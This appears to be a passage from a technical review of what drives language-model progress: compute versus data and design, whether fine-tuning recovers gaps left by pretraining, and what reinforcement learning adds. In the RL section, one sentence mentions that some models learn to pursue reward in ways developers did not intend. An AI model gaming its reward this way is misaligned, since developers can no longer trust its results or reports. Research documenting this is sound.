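The familiar range of 60–95% for scaling comes from adding the first two columns for every pair that Ho and colleagues compared. They can't separate better data from better algorithms, but better data would mostly appear in the last column. That column is larger than the one before it in every pair. Ho has since called this weak evidence that better data drove much of the progress, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes changed which column was larger.

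In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from larger models and more text, while Patel and Han's 2026 experiment compared data and design with compute held fixed. A rough calculation puts the two on one scale. Training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about 4,750-fold in six years. If Patel and Han's 15-fold joint gain from data and design also held for the largest models, compute would account for 76% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, data for 17% and model design for 7%. That is a large assumption, because their own models were so small.

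Later work has raised the estimated pace of progress and changed the explanation for it. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, guessed that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. This guess includes post-training. He doubted that algorithms alone could be responsible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs but appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient.

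Ho suggests that much of the gain comes from better data, including synthetic text and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Some studies find very fast progress even though they try to exclude distilled models, but Ho isn't convinced by their numbers.

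His other explanation is that a few changes in design become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues found that the innovations they tested, combined with published estimates for the ones they couldn't test, account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Their extrapolated total of 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets, which depends heavily on the fitted slopes, has three parts:

- 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to Transformers
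- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla advice on model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying more compute to two ideas rather than from steadily finding new ones.

The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection, tokenizers, smaller innovations and errors in their own slopes as possible reasons for the gap. Fogelson, one of the team, stressed in an online discussion that they don't claim data must account for it. They ran no experiments on data and based their rough allowance for data, a factor of at most 3, on older corpora in DataComp-LM. Patel and Han's factor of 12 is larger partly because it includes newer corpora such as UltraFineWeb.

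Similar headline rates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the required compute or cost halves every six to eight months. Two of them measure training efficiency. The third measures the cost of running a model, and the essay attributes most of that improvement to distillation, so the similar numbers don't confirm one another.

### What separates published models

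Comparisons between models from the same period avoid extrapolating over a decade. Liu and colleagues used regression on 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024 to test how well they could predict benchmark scores from the number of parameters and training tokens alone. They compared this with a predictor that could also use details of the network and the mix of training text. Where developers hadn't published the mix, the team estimated it by having the model write thousands of texts without a prompt and sorting these by type. For web text, the estimated share correlated at 0.92 with the real one.

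The extra details reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% to 28%. The table shows the average error in percentage points. "Median guess" means predicting the same middle score for every model.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, five examples given) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
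| HumanEval (code) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding popular falsehoods) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

A 28% smaller error doesn't mean that data and design account for 28% of a model's ability. On MMLU, size and tokens remove 8.3 points of error and the other features remove 0.4. On TruthfulQA, the figures are 1.0 and 0.5, so the text mix and design matter relatively more. The data features describe how much of the text is code, web pages or books, and they miss most differences in quality within each type. Selection bias of the kind Whitfill described could also make gains from filtering look like gains from scale.

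Apart from scale, most of the influential features described data. The regression found a noticeable effect for only a few design choices, such as how the network encodes word positions. Models with more code in their training text wrote better code but did worse on some language tests, and a share of 15–25% code seemed to balance the two. Models trained on more web text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues trained 460-million-parameter models to check both patterns. The results largely agreed with the regression, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%.

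The 2026 study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* asks how much depends on who builds the model. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The regression is

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

An effect of size x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). The effect for the latest period is 0.69, so methods shared across the industry brought a gain equivalent to about 7.5 times as much compute. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 47% remains unexplained after the regression accounts for compute, period and developer. Even among one developer's models, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute.

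Compute was the main source of improvement among the highest-scoring models. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold. That increase contributed 2.9 on the log-odds scale, more than the total gain of 2.5, while the difference between the two developers contributed 0.3. Small models improved for other reasons. Nvidia's Minitron 4B slightly outscored Google's older Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. The difference between these developers contributed 0.8 and progress shared across developers contributed 0.7, which together offset the loss of 1.4 from using less compute.

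The estimated developer advantages range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft, relative to a group of small developers. These figures combine data, fine-tuning, help from larger models and engineering skill. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, trained on synthetic text, and the estimate may leave out the compute used for the models that wrote it. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors almost as large as the effects, so the study can't show that these three differ from the small developers.

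Compute figures for many closed models, including GPT-4.5, are third-party estimates. When the team removed the models with such estimates, scaling remained the largest contributor at the frontier. But the contributions published for this version add up to 1.2, while the table gives a total of 2.5, so this version is a weak check on the size of the effect.

### What laboratories credit for their own gains

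Developers know what they changed between models but rarely publish how much each change contributed. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from using AI in its own research. The company attributed Argon's above-trend capability score to more compute and organizational investment, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article on the news site Decrypt.

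In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasised the use of AI systems to help improve their successors. He told the *Financial Times* that this was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* reports (Faisal, 2026). According to Faisal, the systems helped with network design, tuning, debugging and generating training data.

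The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though a laboratory can get useful help from AI without measurably increasing its overall pace. Neither account includes a breakdown of how much came from data and how much from design. "Self-improvement" describes who or what did the research, which could produce a cleaner corpus, a better optimizer or a new reward for RL.

AI laboratories have published little support for their numerical estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Anthropic has also estimated progress in post-training at threefold a year. Epoch AI describes that figure as an informal estimate with no reasoning given.

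### Post-training and conduct

Patel and Han, Ho and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues all measured pretraining. None of them varied the training objective while holding data and design fixed, so their results don't measure how much problem framing contributes. Patel and Han acknowledge that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Ho's 2026 review cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on tests such as GPQA (hard science questions) and MATH as they would have with about ten times more pretraining compute.

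The study of 809 models includes fine-tuned models but can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Its data contain 770 entries built on 211 base models, and a fine-tuned model usually gets the same compute figure as its base. Any difference from post-training is therefore counted in the developer effect or the unexplained remainder. The study also excludes reasoning models. When ten of them were added, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

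Almost all the tests in these comparisons measure knowledge, reasoning, code or text prediction. None measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, follows its developer's intentions or admits what it doesn't know. TruthfulQA comes closest, but Liu and colleagues ran it on base models, before any post-training.

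## Whether fine-tuning can make up for what pretraining left out

If a base model reasons badly, its developer can pretrain a new one on better data or try to improve the existing one in post-training, which usually costs far less. A catch-up test measures how well this second option works. Researchers pretrain one model with a certain kind of data, such as worked reasoning, and another without it. They then give the second model extra fine-tuning and check whether it reaches the first model's score.

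A model that falls short in such a test may have reached a limit that more fine-tuning can't overcome. Or it may still have been improving when the researchers stopped, in which case fine-tuning can supply the missing ingredient but takes more training to do so than pretraining would have. Researchers need to try several amounts of late training to tell the two apart. The result also depends on whether both models end up with the same total amount of the ingredient.

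### Reasoning data in pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline trained only on general web pages, mathematical text and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers replaced 20% of that text. One used a narrow set of 1.2 million carefully chosen problems, with answers written by stronger models and averaging more than 10,000 tokens. Another used a broad set of 336 billion tokens, with shorter answers of uneven quality, and the third used both sets.

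The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data and applied the same RL to the baseline and the combined-data model. Each column of the table uses a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT on the narrow set | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Narrow | 55.0 | 37.3 | not tested |
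| Broad | 64.1 | 46.7 | not tested |
| Combined | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that the advantage of early reasoning data grows at every stage, but their detailed results are less uniform. On the eight benchmarks they used after RL, the combined-data model's lead over the baseline fell from 20.8 points before RL to 18.7 after it. Four benchmarks appear at all three stages, and the table gives the baseline's score first and the combined-data model's second.

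| Benchmark | After pretraining | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.7 / 85.1 | 81.2 / 92.8 | 83.8 / 93.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 34.6 / 59.6 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 72.1 / 87.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.7 / 65.4 | 52.1 / 73.5 | 41.1 / 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.6 / 43.6 | 39.5 / 55.5 | 36.7 / 56.9 |

In mathematics, post-training closed much of the gap between the baseline and the stronger model, though the stronger model had little room left to improve on GSM8K. On MMLU the gap grew from 4 points to 32, mainly because the baseline's score fell by 20 points. The baseline may have forgotten facts or had trouble giving its answers in the expected form, neither of which would be a failure to learn reasoning. The team also switched testing software after pretraining, which could account for some of the change.

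### Doubling the baseline's fine-tuning

To test the hypothesis that more fine-tuning can make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, Akter and colleagues gave the baseline twice as much SFT data. It scored 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data, and the researchers judged the hypothesis false.

Their table lists the baseline at 26.6 before the doubling, which would mean the extra data added 7.4 points. But 26.6 appears to be an average over several SFT sets, while the reasoning-pretrained models in the same table used only the narrow set. The baseline scored 29.9 with that set. The doubled run probably used it too, since its instruction-following score of 32.7 is close to the baseline's 30.6 with the narrow set and well below the baseline's scores with the other sets. If so, doubling added only 4.1 points. That is 55% of the gap between the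 baseline and the weakest reasoning-pretrained model, and about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the strongest.

Most of the remaining gap to the weakest model came from one coding benchmark, where the doubled baseline scored 14.6 and the other model 24.8. In science, the doubled baseline was slightly ahead, 40.7 to 40.0. Because only one model was pretrained on each data mix, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

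The two models also trained on very different amounts of reasoning data. Reasoning data made up a fifth of one model's 1 trillion pretraining tokens, or 200 billion. The original SFT stage used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. The baseline with doubled SFT therefore trained on roughly 96 billion tokens of reasoning data, and the other model on 248 billion. The baseline would need about five rounds of the original SFT, instead of two, to match that amount. Doubling the SFT also added no new examples, because the original stage already made four passes over a set of 1.2 million.

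The experiment is good evidence that a developer can't replace reasoning-rich pretraining with a modest increase in SFT. Akter and colleagues go further and write that later training "cannot fully replicate" the early foundation, but they didn't test later training at anything close to the same scale.

### The same reasoning data, introduced later

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, kept the total amount of reasoning data fixed and varied only when it entered training. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on general mathematical web text and worked solutions, with the solutions making up 20% of all tokens. In some runs they added the solutions only after a delay, so the solutions made up a larger share of the remaining tokens.

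| Part of the run before reasoning data starts | Share of reasoning data afterward | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.744 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.754 |
| 40% | 33% | 1.771 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.853 |
| 80% | 100% | 2.411 |

Delaying the reasoning data until 40% of the run had passed raised the loss by only 1.5%. The large increase came when all the reasoning data was left to the end, with no general text alongside it. General text itself seems to matter. In a separate comparison by Huang and colleagues, a model trained only on worked solutions, with the same 277 million tokens repeated about 36 times, reached a loss of 7.5, while a model trained on a mix with 20% worked solutions reached 1.6.

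The researchers recommend mixing in reasoning data from the start, since delaying it never improved the result. But the models were small and received no SFT or RL afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether post-training would widen or remove these differences.

### Small collections of specialist text

Reasoning data is fairly easy to produce in bulk because stronger models can write it. A company with a private archive of legal or medical text can't get more of it this way, and usually fine-tunes a finished model on the text it has.

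In 2026, researchers at a firm that sells data curation tested adding specialist data during pretraining. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% of those tokens coming from a specialist collection of about 300 million tokens. At 5%, the collection was repeated about 33 times. They then trained every model on the collection alone until its loss on held-out specialist text stopped falling. Models that had not seen the collection in pretraining could therefore train on it for as long as it helped, which makes this a fairer test of whether they can catch up than a fixed amount of SFT.

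The table compares fine-tuned models with and without early exposure. The last column shows how far early exposure brought the small model toward a 3-billion-parameter model that had only general pretraining.

| Collection | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75-fold | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold | 133% |
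| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold | 23% |

The small model beat the larger one on proofs. The loss reductions look small next to the token savings because loss falls slowly late in pretraining.

The researchers attribute the advantage of early exposure mainly to overfitting during fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on specialist text alone began to memorize it after about five passes. During pretraining, a model can usefully train on that text many more times because it is mixed with general text, as Sedova and colleagues also found. A model with early exposure also starts fine-tuning with a lower loss on the specialist text, so it needs smaller changes and forgets less of its general knowledge.

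Adding specialized data early in pretraining doesn't always work best. With only 30 million tokens of music, a long pretraining run repeated them too often, and adding them at 1% of the mix in the last 20 billion tokens worked better. A collection of 3 million tokens led to overfitting even when added this late. The best share of specialized data was also smaller for longer runs. It was 10% for runs under 30 billion tokens, while at about 280 billion tokens a 2% share overtook a 5% share. Early exposure also helped less when the general corpus already contained similar text.

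The firm has a commercial interest in persuading customers to pretrain models on their own data. Its economic case also assumes heavy use, because pretraining a small specialist model costs more than fine-tuning a larger general one, and the firm estimates that lower running costs make up the difference only after about 1 trillion tokens of use.

### How much better fine-tuning can recover

A test of whether fine-tuning can make up for what pretraining left out is only fair if the fine-tuning is done well. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, showed that ordinary fine-tuning can be a weak baseline. They found that replay, which mixes general text back into fine-tuning and is usually used to stop a model from forgetting what it already knows, can also make the model better at the new skill.

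Their main experiments trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target area. They measured data efficiency, defined as how many times as much target data the comparison method would need to reach the same loss. Adding replay to fine-tuning raised data efficiency 1.87-fold for instruction following, 1.49-fold for mathematics and 1.09-fold for code.

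They then removed the break between the two stages by keeping the learning rate high until the last tenth of the whole run, instead of letting it fall to its minimum and raising it again for fine-tuning. This change alone made a large difference (second column). The last two columns are gains over this improved method.

| Target skill | Single schedule, compared with ordinary fine-tuning | Adding replay | Adding replay and moving some target data earlier |
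|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9.92 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 6.37 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instruction following | 2.77 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

For code, replay at the end recovered the full gain available from arranging the data better. It recovered 67% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, for mathematics and 46% for instruction following. Early exposure still helped with those two skills, but in mathematics it added a factor of only about 1.35, compared with 6.37 from a better learning-rate schedule. If researchers compare early data with a poorly designed fine-tuning stage, early data will seem more necessary than it is.

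Most outside developers can't use the better schedule, because it requires a copy of the model from before the learning rate came down, and companies seldom release one. But anyone can use replay, which improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by up to 2% when Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Replay doesn't fully replace early exposure. When the data-curation firm tried replay at 10% and 20% in its music experiment, the models without early exposure still did worse than those with it.

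### Skills that fade after more training

Two models with the same score after post-training may respond differently to further training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested models after one such further stage in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, post-trained them on a skill such as music notation, and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated, such as chemistry, as a later user might. One member of the team also worked on the data-curation firm's study.

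Some of the models were trained on part of the music data during pretraining, at most once. After post-training had continued until it no longer helped, these models were hardly better at music than the others. An ordinary catch-up test would have ended there, and the result would have looked like a full recovery. But after the chemistry stage, the models pretrained on music data had kept more of their skill in music than the others.

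In a second experiment, every model was trained on each piece of music data exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Putting more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes.

One explanation for why later fine-tuning can erase a skill learned in post-training uses a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of a feature is the product of two weights, a · b. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can change. A feature that general pretraining never uses therefore stays at zero, and post-training can learn the new skill only by altering features that other tasks share. Later fine-tuning overwrites those shared features. If specialist text makes up a share α of pretraining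 and the feature has strength β in that text, its effective strength is αβ. Once αβ passes a threshold, the network learns a separate feature for the skill, which unrelated fine-tuning does not alter.

In this simplified network, later training can't create the missing feature. Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, and a weak feature can still grow, so in practice later training is more likely to be slow to strengthen the feature than unable to. The experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether a skill would survive RL any better.

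### Broad data early, a few hard examples late

Akter and colleagues' results from their four models also suggest that pretraining and SFT need different data. In pretraining, the broad set beat the narrow one by 9 points. In SFT, the narrow set did better, with an average score of 45.0 across the reasoning-pretrained models, compared with 31.5 for the broad set. Doubling the broad SFT data changed the average by only 0.2 points and lowered the mathematics score by 4.9.

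Akter and colleagues attribute the reversal to quality, but the runs also differed in the amount of training text. Each used 4.8 million examples, and the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens in the narrow set but about 550 in the broad one, so SFT on the narrow set used roughly 18 times as many answer tokens. When they kept only the broad set's longest answers, about 2% of the total, the tested model's score rose from 32.8 to 42.7. Long, detailed reasoning helps in SFT, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from that of the amount of text. Training on the narrow set also led to worse instruction following, with a score of 43.6 compared with 54.6 for the broad set.

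Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, offer a mathematical reason for the pattern. They study a small model that sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to work out the linear rule connecting them. Suppose one direction in the input has variance s in the pretraining data and s + δ in the final test. With long prompts, the pretrained model in effect divides by s, so its relative error in that direction is about

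1 − (s + δ)/s = −δ/s

For δ = 1, the error has size 1 if pretraining covered the direction well (s = 1) and 10 if coverage was thin (s = 0.1). Broad pretraining keeps s from being very small in any direction the model may need later.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) replaces what the model learned in pretraining only in the directions that the SFT examples cover. The ideal examples therefore cover only what pretraining left out, and these are the examples on which the pretrained model performs worst. In practice, examples also contain ordinary material that the model had already learned well, so a larger SFT set overwrites more good pretrained values with less reliable ones.

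Javanmard and colleagues simulated supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with inputs of 400 dimensions. When the SFT data overlapped with the pretraining data, more examples reduced the error at first, then increased it to a peak at about 400 examples. With strong interference, even a very large set did worse than the best small one. A transformer with 9.5 million parameters also got worse beyond a certain number of examples.

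Both models worked on artificial regression problems, not text. The theory shows how a large SFT dataset could weaken the benefits of good pretraining, but nobody has shown that this happened in the 8-billion-parameter models. Differences in answer length are an equally plausible cause of those models' results.

### Expensive to add or impossible to add

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a limit on fine-tuning, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. Its main evidence is that supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. A thousand examples could hardly have taught the skill from nothing, so the model probably had most of it already. That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but it doesn't show that longer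 post-training would fail to add a skill the model lacked.

It is hard to argue that pretraining sets an absolute limit, in principle, on what supervised fine-tuning can teach a model. Both reduce next-token loss, and a developer who fine-tuned on hundreds of billions of varied tokens would in effect be pretraining again. Mid-training is already a step in that direction. Reinforcement learning is different because it depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally.

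Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, describes a skill that ordinary pretraining can leave out. Allen-Zhu gave base models three people's birth years, added statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's birth year. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Even after 1 trillion tokens of high-quality web text, no model with up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50%, where chance is 33%, and lost most of that lead when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

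Allen-Zhu advises developers to include reasoning examples early in pretraining, because post-training tends to sharpen skills a model already has. But the study tested the models before any SFT or RL, so it identifies a gap but doesn't measure how hard it would be to fill later.

How hard it is to make up for gaps in pretraining depends heavily on the supply of data. A developer who can generate more worked reasoning can keep fine-tuning and may eventually close the gap. A developer with only 300 million tokens of specialist text can't, because the model starts to memorize the text after a few passes. In that case, recovering the lost performance takes a larger model, more general pretraining, or a new pretraining run that includes the specialist text.

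## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning with checked answers trains a model only on its own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning can use any example someone can write. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reinforcement learning can produce abilities the base model lacked or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. Both sides compare pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after the training. They get opposite results largely because they test different kinds of problems.

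### Learning from checked attempts

Olmo 3's RL on mathematics and code was RL with verifiable rewards: the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more probable. In the most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an answer's reward r is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The size and direction of the change in its probability depend on its advantage,

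A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, which is why the Olmo team dropped such groups. With 16 attempts per group, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would produce a correct answer in about one group in 625.

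RL may still be able to teach a model to solve such a problem. Training on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones, and a reward that gives partial credit can distinguish between wrong answers. But the program usually checks only the final answer, so RL can also reinforce faulty reasoning. Some models also learn to pursue reward in ways their developers didn't intend.

### Base models with many attempts

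The main evidence that RL adds little comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared RL-trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, code and problems with images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then usually went ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

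The team also ran its own RL on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
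| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, so it is almost certain to solve both within 256 attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.1%. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but its average with 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 61%.

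Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model got right, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the RL-trained model's answers, but the team checked this on only two problems.

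Yue and colleagues conclude that base models consistently overtake RL-trained ones, which is slightly stronger than their results support. When they compared six RL algorithms, all six resulting models solved slightly more of MATH-500 in 256 attempts than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), a difference of a few questions. The results better fit the interpretation that moderate RL left the range of problems the model could solve about the same and longer RL narrowed it. Some of the narrowing may come from repetition, since 450 steps at 128 problems per step meant going through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Yue and colleagues left open whether RL at a larger scale would change the result.

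A smaller experiment is consistent with their results for short RL runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early gain came from putting answers in the expected format. But when RL continued for 2,000 more steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy regardless of answer format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

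The base models could have learned more than RL taught them. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested models only on problems that their base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. RL-trained models solved a modest share of these, and models trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more. *MATH-Beyond* suggests that RL often fails to find good solutions that the model could learn if it saw them.

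### Problems the starting model never solved

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, which continues RL for much longer than usual. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, ProRL extended a model's range on puzzles made of letters in a grid, which the base model did badly on. They thought such evidence, from large mixed training sets, made it hard to tell how RL finds a new strategy. They wrote programming puzzles in a language they had invented, based on a 2010 browser game, so no model could have seen the syntax.

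Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, so they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles, and then its score rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

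The failed and successful runs used the same base model and puzzles but different rewards. The reward is part of problem framing, so what looks like a limit of the base model can partly reflect how the developer scored its attempts.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining. Their small model first learned rules for replacing short strings of symbols with single symbols. In RL, it had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, but the step-by-step solutions to the harder problems didn't fit. With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it solved problems at those difficulty levels within 16 attempts by merging several legal steps into one.

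The result also held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved circuits too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Because the limit ruled out the slow method, these tests show that RL can teach useful shortcuts, but not that the starting model would have failed if it had been allowed to write more.

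Pretraining data affected whether the shortcuts appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two corpora with about the same share of string-shortening steps. RL later produced shortcuts when these steps often came in succession in the corpus, but few when they were more scattered. Counting the relevant examples in each corpus would not have revealed this difference.

### Combining skills the model already has

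Many hard problems require combining familiar steps in a new way. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that alter strings, for example by reversing them, and then hid the definitions. After RL that included pairs of functions, the model could apply one function to the output of another, and it could handle longer chains than it had practiced. Neither RL on single functions alone nor fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers had this effect.

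To explain the earlier negative results, Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark on which the base model already does well with many attempts leaves RL no room to show a new skill. An independent summary, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that the RL-trained model's pass@k lead on single functions disappeared as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but remained on chains of three or more.

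Later studies found that training a model on individual skills is rarely enough to teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with training on sequences of operations. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The pattern held for Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models usually failed on problems that needed two skills, even after mastering both skills through RL.

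Researchers disagree about whether a model must have seen combinations of steps before RL begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems if its fine-tuning data had contained chains of two. Without such data, RL brought no improvement, although the model could already do each step. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also conclude that RL maintains but doesn't increase the depth of combination learned in supervised fine-tuning.

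Two differences may explain why Yuan and colleagues found more. Their RL training included chains of two, which a model might occasionally solve without practice, whereas *Select and Improve* started with longer chains. They also started from a large pretrained model, which, as Abdulsalam and colleagues point out, may have learned something from ordinary text about combining steps.

Some of the 2026 experiments use larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second depended on the answer to the first. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% accuracy on chains of three problems after RL on these pairs, compared with 58.5% after RL on the original problems. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether RL produced new solutions or made existing ones more reliable. The largest model in any of these studies, one of Ma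 and Anand's, has 32 billion parameters, but leading laboratories run RL at a much larger scale.

### Controlling both pretraining and RL

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that both sides are right, but about different problems. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on.

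The program created problems by generating a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and turning it into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the result and every intermediate step were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then applied GRPO with about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

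- On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved accuracy with one attempt but never raised pass@128.
- On problems with 11–14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved in 128 attempts, RL on that same range raised pass@128 by 42 points.
- On problems with 15–20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, the same training raised pass@128 by about 26 points, although RL had included none of them.
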